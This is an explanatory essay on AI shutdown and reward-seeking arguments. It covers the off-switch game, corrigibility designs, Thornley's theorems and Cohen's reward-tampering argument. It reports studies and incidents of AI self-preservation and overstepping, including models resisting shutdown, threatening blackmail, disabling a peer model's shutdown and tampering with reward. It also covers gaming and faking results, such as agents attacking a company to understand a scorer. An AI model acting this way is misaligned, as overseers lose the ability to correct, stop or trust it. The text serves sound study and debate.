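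Another commenter asked why the argument that most generalizations are unwanted doesn't also rule out image recognition and helpful assistants. The commenter noted that in CoinRun, moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to correct the agent's behaviour. The agent learned to seek the coin even though an enormous number of strange goals still fitted the data.

This is also the main difficulty for Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the reward of every unvisited state can vary freely, much as the answer to every unseen sum can in the overfitting argument. Networks extend patterns from training rather than filling such gaps at random. If they do the same with goals, the fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) isn't the probability that a trained system will avoid shutdown.

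It doesn't follow that the probability is low. An agent with a strong habit of finishing tasks might extend it to situations where shutdown would leave a task unfinished. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. They have further arguments for this, including that networks favour functions whose outputs change gradually, but the failure of the counting argument alone can't justify so low a figure.

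### Turner's reassessment

Turner now sharply criticizes how people use his theorems. In his 2024 memo, he wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" proving them, and blamed the idea, which he now rejects, that reinforcement learning produces systems that aim to maximize reward. In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited both papers. His complaint is about the theorems' relevance to trained systems, and he doesn't report any error in the proofs.

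He had spoken more warmly of the second paper. He still found its theory beautiful and thought it informative about decision-makers that choose according to outcomes they care about, such as the number of diamonds a decision produces. He said he was proud of the first paper and considered it well written within its scope. But he thought the first paper made the mistake about reward very strongly, and the second less strongly. He had also come to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI safety.

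In the memo, Turner disputes the claim that training a model on text and then lightly adjusting it with human feedback would produce a schemer by default. He says he is not arguing that alignment is easy. He supports testing systems for scheming and preparing firm responses in case they seek power, and he worries about people turning AI models into agents and giving them large projects.

A commenter asked about a different kind of training, which rewards a capable system for results over a very long period until it learns to pursue outcomes in many situations. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency." But it wasn't obvious to him that this would lead to catastrophe by default. Developers have since moved further towards rewarding results, so his criticism of the counting argument is less reassuring about present systems than about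 the ones he had in mind.

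## The off-switch game and tests of shutdown

In Turner and colleagues' theorems, shutdown is one more state with a reward, and nobody in the model has a reason for switching the agent off. In practice, people usually do have a reason, and an agent could learn something from it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea formally and reaches a more reassuring result. In this model, a machine that aims to give people what they want, but isn't sure what that is, does best to leave its off switch alone.

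### A robot that asks first

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximize the human's utility, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. She knows, but she can't write her preferences down well enough for anyone to program them into the robot.

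Suppose that, as far as the robot can tell, the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2,

and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore waits. It would still wait if it were 99 percent sure that the action was good, though the expected value of waiting would be only slightly higher, at 9.9 against 9.8 for acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning supports a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a maximizer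 worse off on average.

The result depends on the human having a reason for her choice. If lightning switched off half of all waiting robots, regardless of what they were proposing, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would be worth 2, so the robot would do better to act.

A human who sometimes makes mistakes falls between these cases. If she misjudges the action with probability *e*, waiting is worth

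0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*.

If the human errs 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth 5. At 40 percent it is worth 2, the same as acting, and above that the robot bypasses her. For the robot that is 99 percent sure, the limit is an error rate of 1 percent. In this example, the robot waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be acting on its own.

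It is sometimes right to keep a person from switching a robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants will be easy to correct but bad at choosing useful actions, and this loss of usefulness grows with the number of available actions.

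### The assumptions behind the result

Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, has treated the result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) examines the proof's assumptions. He adapts Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant considering whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 90 percent chance of approving, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5.

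Now suppose there is a probability ε that her answer is misleading, because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which drops below 40 once ε passes about 1.2 percent. Rob would still lose nothing by listening, if he could then do as he liked. But deferring means obeying the answer, and if ε were 2 percent, a Rob who was free to ignore Alice would book the hotel whatever she said.

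Neth also questions two of the proof's assumptions. The first is that the robot maximizes expected utility. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may rationally avoid information, because the information could mislead it. The second is that the robot is certain it will revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact revision is computationally intractable, so real systems can at best approximate it. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, who later extended the game, cite a finding that the main results hold only if asking has no downside. In the hotel example, a question that annoyed Alice by more than 0.5 would not be worth asking.

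Neth accepts that a Rob with sensible starting beliefs is right to book the hotel if Alice's answers are unreliable. But people turned to the game because they didn't know how to write a correct reward function, and they presumably don't know how to write correct starting beliefs either.

This seems a more serious objection than the 1.2 percent figure, because the model gives some protection when the stakes are high. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that an action is worth +10 but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is worth −1,000. It will then let a human decide, even one who is wrong almost half the time. The danger comes from a robot whose starting beliefs don't include the disaster. Neth's example is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

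*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) still assumes a rational human, but she no longer knows everything the AI knows. In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files that works on only one version of her operating system, the old or the new. She knows which version she has, the AI knows which version the code is for, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code; not running it is worth 0.

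| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **She has the old version** | 3 | −5 |
| **She has the new version** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, her best policy is to allow the code only if she has the new version, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Both players want the same thing and neither makes a mistake, but under their best joint plan the AI sometimes acts without giving her a chance to stop it.

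If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer. Even so, Garber and colleagues prove that telling the human more, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. In their examples, the AI bypasses the human only when doing so serves her. Because the game gives both players the same payoffs, it can't show what happens when the AI has the wrong goal, which is when people most need the switch.

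### Designs that fail on paper

The off-switch game built on an earlier paper with a less hopeful result. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They take a shutdown button as a simple test case and look for a utility function that would make an agent:

1. shut down if someone presses the button;
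2. not try to prevent anyone from pressing it;
3. not try to get it pressed;
4. build other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious design rewards the agent for shutting down once someone has pressed the button. Suppose the agent expects 10 from normal operation, the reward for shutting down is 4, and the chance of a press is 50 percent. Leaving the button alone is worth 7. By deceiving its programmers, the agent could cut the chance of a press to 10 percent, at the price of getting 9 instead of 10 from its work. Deceiving them is worth

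0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5,

so it deceives them. If the reward is 16, the problem reverses. Leaving the button alone is worth 13, but if the agent can raise the chance of a press to 90 percent at the same price, doing so is worth 15.3. An agent that can't reach the button might even do harm so that someone else will press it. A reward of 10 removes both temptations, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it won a lottery, for instance, it would again have a reason to prevent its shutdown.

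Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way to keep the two sides equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the designers adjust the shutdown reward for each action the agent might take, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. Such an agent shuts down on command, and it won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press in the way just described. But it plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so if it writes software to control heavy machinery, it won't make any effort to ensure that the machinery also stops on command.

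The agent also has an incentive to have its own button pressed when it is unlucky. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the adjustment makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, so the agent builds it.

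Soares and colleagues also considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function, the remedy that the off-switch game later used. They imagine a system that must maximize people's inner satisfaction and is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would learn about the drugs from people but still resist being turned off, because under its definition of the goal, their objections give it no reason to stop drugging them. Neth's point about starting beliefs is similar, since in both cases the agent can learn only what its designers have left open.

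Refuting a proposed design with these models takes fewer bridge principles than making a prediction with them. Someone who proposes a utility function as a safe design is claiming that it works, and a counterexample with a single coin toss is enough to refute that claim. The counterexample doesn't show that present AI systems have the flaw, because developers train them rather than write utility functions for them. Soares and colleagues called their constructions "toy models". They expected any eventual solution to look quite different and suggested that it might mean giving up utility maximization altogether.

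### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems about agents that can influence a shutdown button. One theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. If the agent prefers what it expects when nobody presses the button to what it expects when somebody does, it will reliably try to prevent a press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans by working backwards from its later choices, and that it cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. His theorems suggest that many agents will interfere with the button even if they must give up something to do so, and an earlier abstract of the paper adds that more patient agents will give up more.

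In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting from the street than drop it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that would rather keep working might prefer to stop once a person asks. It might take the request as evidence of danger, as in the off-switch game, or it might care about doing what people ask, in which case it does care about tampering. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering. Thorstad replies that an agent can fail to do everything we want without being so indifferent to us that it ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Thorstad is right that the theorem can't settle whether an agent would stop when asked, but his dog example can't either, because the answer depends on what training does to the agent's preferences.

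The theorem also suggests designing a safe agent to have no preference between the button being pressed and not being pressed, even if one outcome improves slightly. This is a preferential gap, which requires incomplete preferences. Thornley therefore proposed agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers collecting three coins in five steps to collecting two in five steps, but has no preference between a long history and a short one, however many coins each contains.

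According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents to behave like this in grid games, where an agent collects coins and can reach a button that delays the end of the game. They scored an agent's neutrality between game lengths with the formula

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where each *p* is the probability that the agent brings about a particular length. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent brings about each half the time, 0.47 if it brings about one of them nine times in ten, and 0 if it always brings about the same one. They also measured how many coins the agent collected compared with the best possible total for a game of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

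Thorstad objects to how much a neutral agent gives up. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long one nine. An ordinary agent always delays the end and gets nine. A neutral agent delays it half the time and gets five on average, and the loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. The hope is that an agent with no preference about a game's length won't give anything up to influence it, but it is unclear how far success in these games carries over to obedience, since an agent that delays the end half the time isn't obeying anyone.

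Other researchers have used the same models to develop different designs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining uncertainty with incomplete preferences. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escapes control it will switch itself off instead of harming people. Goldstein accepts Soares and colleagues' point that such a system has a reason to manipulate people into pressing the button, but argues that this problem is not so serious.

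### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

In a study by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

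In this version of the test, the models had no instruction to accept shutdown. Adding one to the user's prompt reduced resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when also instructed to comply even if its task was unfinished. This fell to 2 percent when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter prompts raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 percent. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the prompt. If so, Grok 4's behaviour depended heavily on details that a person would barely notice.

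Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from these results. The models did nothing harmful, the study covered a single task, clearer instructions weakened the effect, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The last point is true only of the versions of the test that told the models to comply. In the versions without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted, and the argument for AI risk is about capable models.

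Researchers have since begun to broaden the evidence. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) mentions a December 2025 test by Palisade in which a robot also showed some resistance to shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to turn any trajectory (the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task) into a shutdown test.

### Survival, unfinished work and role-play

A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival, wants to finish its task, finds the instructions confusing, or is playing the part of an AI that resists. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out in Palisade's test and traces the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that accepting shutdown took priority.

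Thorstad describes two further variations of the test, run on three leading models. Resistance vanished when the models were told in the prompt how to comply, and also when they were told that the operators would wipe them and replace them with a more capable model. The second result is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive, since they should then have resisted more when told they would be wiped.

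These findings are compatible with Omohundro's argument. His chess robot resisted shutdown so that it could keep playing chess, not from a survival instinct, and a model that keeps going to finish its maths problems is doing something similar. But the models stopped resisting once someone told them clearly which instruction mattered more, whereas the robot's goal would not have changed. The results therefore support a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which a system protects a task it has just received, but they don't show that training has given models a general tendency to protect themselves.

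Confusion can explain only part of the behaviour. The original prompts that told models to allow shutdown were about as clear as telling a student to hand over her pen if anyone asks for it during a quiz, and a student told that doesn't usually hide the pen. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication of DeepMind's work, concludes that apparent alignment failures sometimes have mundane causes. But it used Palisade's original, less strict measure and didn't try other ways of shutting a model down.

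The models' behaviour in Anthropic's experiments is harder to explain by unfinished work. In the best-known case from its study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reports that models sometimes resorted to blackmail when the only pressure on them was the threat of replacement, and that explicit warnings in the prompt didn't stop the behaviour. It also reports that in simpler scenarios, models always complied with shutdown if their instructions contained no conflicting goals.

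Role-play is a more plausible explanation here than in the maths test. The emails contain a threat, a secret and a deadline, and a model trained on a lot of fiction could continue the plot without caring whether it survives. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI system with access to real email could do the same damage while playing a part. But if the plot causes the behaviour, it should be rare in ordinary work, whereas a desire to survive could affect what the model does in any setting. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a related finding by a Google DeepMind team that scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of a goal. Business customers' prompts almost never do.

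The main study covered in the Fortune article points the other way. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect another AI model from shutdown, using prompts that didn't stress any task or goal. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when its past dealings with the other model had been good. Neither finishing a task nor the model's own survival explains this very well. The models may have been imitating human loyalty, which would again be a kind of role-play, but no one reasoning only from what helps an agent reach its goals would have predicted that friendly past dealings would be the trigger.

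Some tests try to separate bias from good reasons for keeping a system. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes one by Migliarini and colleagues, in which a model judges whether to replace one piece of software with another. The model is the current software in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. The test counts a model as biased if it invents drawbacks to switching when it would be replaced but dismisses equivalent drawbacks when it would be the replacement. Swapping the roles rules out a general bias against upgrades, but not the possibility that the model argues for whichever side it is assigned.

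Even a consistent choice to keep running doesn't reveal a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) makes this point about its own test, in which a small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP. To tell the possible causes apart, researchers would have to vary them separately. BlueDot Impact suggests raising the stakes of the task, or making the shutdown look like a system fault, while keeping the instructions clear. If resistance returned under higher stakes, attachment to the task would explain it better than confusion. To test for a more lasting motive, researchers could train a goal into a model instead of stating it in the prompt, and see whether a clear instruction to shut down still overrides it.

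## The argument that an AI trained on reward will seize control of it

Developers train many AI systems with reward, and a natural guess is that such a system will come to want reward itself and try to control whatever supplies it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that under certain conditions an advanced agent would do this, and that the outcome would probably be fatal to humanity.

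### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

Their example starts with a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. Nobody could build such a box, but imagining one lets them set aside the problem of choosing the right thing to reward, which is the problem that led the boat to steer in circles. A camera points at the screen, software reads the number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent doesn't know how its actions affect the reward, so it has to learn this from experience and then choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward over the long term.

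Cohen goes through the example in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. After a while, the agent has a record of past rewards, and at least two hypotheses fit it perfectly:

- **Box hypothesis:** the reward equals the number on the box.
- **Camera hypothesis:** the reward equals the number the camera sees.

An agent that believes the box hypothesis will try to improve the world, while one that believes the camera hypothesis will try to control what the camera sees. To find out which is right, the agent can put a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The software then reads the number on the paper, so the reward matches the paper and the agent drops the box hypothesis.

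Developers might try to prevent this by holding up such a sheet during training and pressing a button to signal that the reward doesn't count. But the agent could then conclude that the reward equals what the camera sees except when someone presses the button, and this hypothesis fits the record equally well. Cohen and colleagues' general result is that their idealized agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". A reward is a message that something in the world is satisfactory, and anything people send to explain what they meant is another message. But Cohen allows that devices like the button might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it.

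The test has to be worth its cost. Suppose the agent's rewards average 0.6 a step, controlling the camera would raise them to 1 if the camera hypothesis is right, and the test costs one step's reward. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability *p* and cares about the next *N* steps, testing pays when

*p* × 0.4 × *N* > 0.6.

The agent needs to care about more than 15 steps if *p* is 10 percent, and more than 1.5 billion steps if *p* is one in a billion.

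Once the agent accepts the camera hypothesis, it could tape a 1 over the lens. But people would notice and switch it off, so Cohen argues that a long-term planner would first make sure that nobody could. Even then, an asteroid or a cosmic ray might damage the camera. If more energy would reduce that risk from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent would take the energy, because using it would not reduce the agent's reward. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Decoder that people would have to compete with the agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth", and would lose.

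### The six assumptions

The argument has six stated assumptions about sufficiently advanced agents and their surroundings. The table lists them as Cohen explains them in the interview, with cases where they might fail.

| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a system can do well without such hypotheses |
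| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents specially designed not to plan this way |
| 3. It doesn't start out nearly certain that the box hypothesis is right | A chess program, for which "I'm rewarded for winning" is far simpler than a theory about computers on Earth |
| 4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
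| 5. Some course of action would let it take over, and it can find one | An agent that can only show text to someone in a sealed room |
| 6. It will beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | Cohen offers no exception |

The model shows that an agent which takes both hypotheses seriously, plans ahead and can test them with little loss will come to favour the camera. All six assumptions are bridge principles, but they differ in how much evidence they need. The sixth is close to true by definition, since "if winning is possible" excludes hopeless contests. The fifth is a large claim about how vulnerable the world is, and no theorem about agents could establish it. The third is also empirical, because it depends on what training leads a system to expect.

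Cohen says the argument serves to "push uncertainty about the way the world is going to go into the assumptions". He also uses the list to look for safer designs. One is an agent that works with a human operator in a sealed room and cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. Another is a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts. It avoids radically new actions because some such hypothesis predicts a bad result for each of them.

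He is less hopeful about using other AI systems as guards. A more advanced agent could offer to take over and secure the guards' rewards forever, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. This objection holds only if the guards want reward for themselves and believe the offer. It would not apply if developers built guards that violated one of the first four assumptions.

### From "under these conditions" to "soon"

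The paper's conclusion is conditional, but comments by Cohen, one of its authors, amount to a forecast. Greek Reporter (2022) quotes a post in which he wrote that, under the conditions the paper identifies, an existential catastrophe "is not just possible, but likely". In the same thread he called the assumptions very plausible.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* kept the argument's conditions, stating that the danger followed "subject to several assumptions". But BGR's *New paper by Google and Oxford scientists* (2022) reported in its headline that the paper claimed AI "will soon destroy mankind". The argument gives no date, and Cohen thinks it plausible, though not particularly likely, that agents this advanced are another 80 years away.

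Another headline, from the technology site Motherboard, presented the paper as concluding that AI "Will Eliminate Humanity". According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, both Cohen and DeepMind, where Hutter also worked, asked for a correction. The dispute concerned whether the headline should mention DeepMind, not the conditions it left out.

### Reward as an adjustment to the network

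*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), an essay from the same year, disputes a premise that comes before all six assumptions, which is that reinforcement learning produces an agent that chooses its actions to get reward. Alexander Turner, who had proved the power-seeking theorems, argued that reward is better understood as something that changes the network during training.

The mathematics of a common family of training algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, shows what he means. Take a network with a single weight *w* that chooses between actions A and B, picking A with probability

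1 / (1 + e^(−*w*)).

When the weight *w* is 0, the network has a 50 percent chance of picking A. Suppose it picks A and the reward is *R*. With a step size of 1, the simplest method raises *w* by *R* × (1 − 0.5). A reward of 1 therefore raises *w* to 0.5 and the chance of picking A next time to 62 percent. A reward of 2 raises *w* to 1 and the chance to 73 percent. The reward determines how much *w* changes, but the network never receives it as an input and need not represent it. Widely used methods replace the raw reward with how much better the result was than expected, which doesn't affect Turner's point.

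Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete its task, but not both. A reward optimizer trained to eat pizza would choose the reward signal over the pizza. Training could instead produce an agent that wants pizza, or one with a set of habits that happen to lead to pizza.

In his 2024 memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner directed the objection at Nick Bostrom, who had written that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. Turner answered that "there is not a single case" in which anyone had used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally does so. In his view, the strongest counterargument is that human brains learn partly by reinforcement, and people often care about something close to their own reward.

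### Replies to the objection

In the interview, Cohen gives two replies. The first is that an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what counts as success in each one. To do this, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. This is true whether or not anyone calls the observation "reward". The second is that a system could hardly earn far more reward than any person without trying to.

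The first reply is strong for agents that have to discover their aims after training. It is weaker when a user states the task in words, though Cohen thinks a chatbot might treat a phrase such as "perfect, that's great" like a score. The second reply assumes the system will keep earning more reward than people do even when the reward signal doesn't match the task. If developers prevent tampering during training, a system that cares only about the task could do just as well at that stage as one that cares about reward.

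Cohen and Turner disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Cohen says a chess program is convinced that reward comes from winning, where others would say it just wants to win, and he regards the two descriptions as equivalent. Much of their remaining disagreement is about the third assumption, namely whether training leaves a system so committed to the task that it never takes the camera hypothesis seriously. Neither Turner's equations nor Cohen's model resolves this.

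Other critics think that Turner's objection covers too few algorithms. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. Some other methods predict the consequences of possible actions and directly choose those with the highest predicted reward. A forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is. Policy-gradient methods are common in training language models, so Turner's objection still applies to many important systems, but not to reinforcement learning in general.

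Evolution seems to offer a counterexample to Cohen's argument. It selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test a tendency only in situations that actually occur, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test a system in situations that have never occurred and correct it much faster. This is a reasonable guess about future algorithms, though faster correction also gives developers more chances to reinforce the task itself.

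### Models that exploit their scoring

The term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. Turner, in a later post on his website TurnTrout, distinguishes specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, from reward optimization, in which it pursues the reward signal for its own sake. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program instead of making the program work is gaming the specification. Turner accepts that leading models do this often, and says his 2022 essay was only about reward optimization.

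As evidence, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards situations in which it could change its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This shows that tampering was rare in that setting, but it is less clear why. He points out that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that a model which writes about getting "higher reward" may only mean doing well.

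The low rate is also consistent with Cohen's theory. On his account, an agent too weak to take over has good reason to leave its reward alone, because people would switch it off if they caught it tampering. Good behaviour in present systems therefore fits both theories, which makes Cohen's prediction about much more advanced agents hard to test before such agents exist.

In 2022, Turner argued that a system is unlikely to make reward its main goal because, early in reinforcement learning, it doesn't yet know that reward exists, so it has no thoughts about reward to reinforce. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner no longer endorses this part of his case. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that models may have learned from their training text that clever AI systems seek reward, and may act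 accordingly. His argument had also relied on a bridge principle, drawn from robots that start out knowing nothing, that didn't hold for the systems developers were building.

Exploiting a score can also have wider effects. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that they had given a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned reward. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that had not been rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. As in the shutdown tests, the wording of the instructions made a large difference. The result fits Turner's view that the effects of reward depend on what the model is already disposed to think. It also shows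 that specification gaming can lead to more serious misbehaviour without the model becoming a reward optimizer.

Evidence from outside such experiments has also grown. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The best-known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding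 the implementation of the scorer".

### Exploiting a score, wanting it and keeping it

These findings strongly support the claim that capable systems exploit flawed scoring, and give some support to the claim that such systems treat the scorer as a goal. The agents in the Hugging Face incident evidently distinguished completing a challenge from satisfying the program that judged it, and they worked hard to learn how that program worked. This resembles the test with the sheet of paper, and it makes Cohen's first and third assumptions more credible for systems of this kind.

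But much of the agents' discussion concerned challenges described as "impossible", for which tricking the scorer may have seemed the only way to pass. Showing that they valued the score above the task would require giving them a challenge they could solve and a separate way to score highly without solving it. An evaluation score also isn't necessarily a reward that changes the network's weights. The agents may have been trying to pass a test, as their instructions required, with little concern for how they did it.

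The incident gives little support to the claim that such systems would seize lasting control. Learning how a scorer works is very different from gaining permanent control of it. The agent in Cohen's model would also avoid attracting attention until it could prevent people from switching it off, so a conspicuous attack would be a poor strategy for it. The incident looks more like the work of agents intent on passing a particular test. That behavior is dangerous even without a plan to take over the world.

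Turner was right that reinforcement learning doesn't produce reward maximizers by definition. This removes one reason for believing Cohen's conclusion but doesn't show that it is false, because something else could lead a system to pursue its score. By July 2026, AI agents had attacked a real company over a score, so anyone who had taken Turner's 2024 statement as a reason to expect otherwise was wrong. The statement may still be true, since it concerned systems that intentionally maximize reward and nobody has established that these agents did.

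Turner has since stated what would prove him wrong about reward optimization. Someone would have to publish a result in which a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward, chose the reward signal over its task more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to interfere with the signal itself, for instance by deceiving whoever assigns the reward. He predicts that this won't happen. The threshold is suitable for identifying reward optimizers but too high for judging safety, because a system that tampered with its reward one time in ten would not meet it. A system that did meet it might still not try to keep control of its reward permanently, depending on how far ahead it planned and whether it thought it could succeed.

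## Why mathematics persuades, and what is lost when results are cited

One objection to formal models is that a clear derivation makes people more confident about the world than the derivation justifies. This is partly a claim about readers, which experimenters can partly test by showing people the same research with and without mathematics.

### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) describes moving in mid-career from pure mathematics to social science, where he thought people often mistook the properties of a model for properties of the real world. He recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market to test whether mathematics impresses people even when it makes no sense.

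Each participant read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects people looking for work. They rated the quality of each study from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts, the first for half of the participants and the second for the rest. The sentence introduced a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

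On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it. The gain depended on what they had studied:

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The overall effect is small compared with the differences between individuals, whose gains had a standard deviation of 21 points. People who had read more than 100 research reports responded to the equation at least as strongly as those who had read between 10 and 100. There were too few medical graduates to show whether the equation impressed them.

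Eriksson suspects that mathematical training explains the difference, but he didn't test this. He also didn't test an irrelevant sentence without an equation, so some of the gain may come from technical language in general. He mentions an earlier study in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

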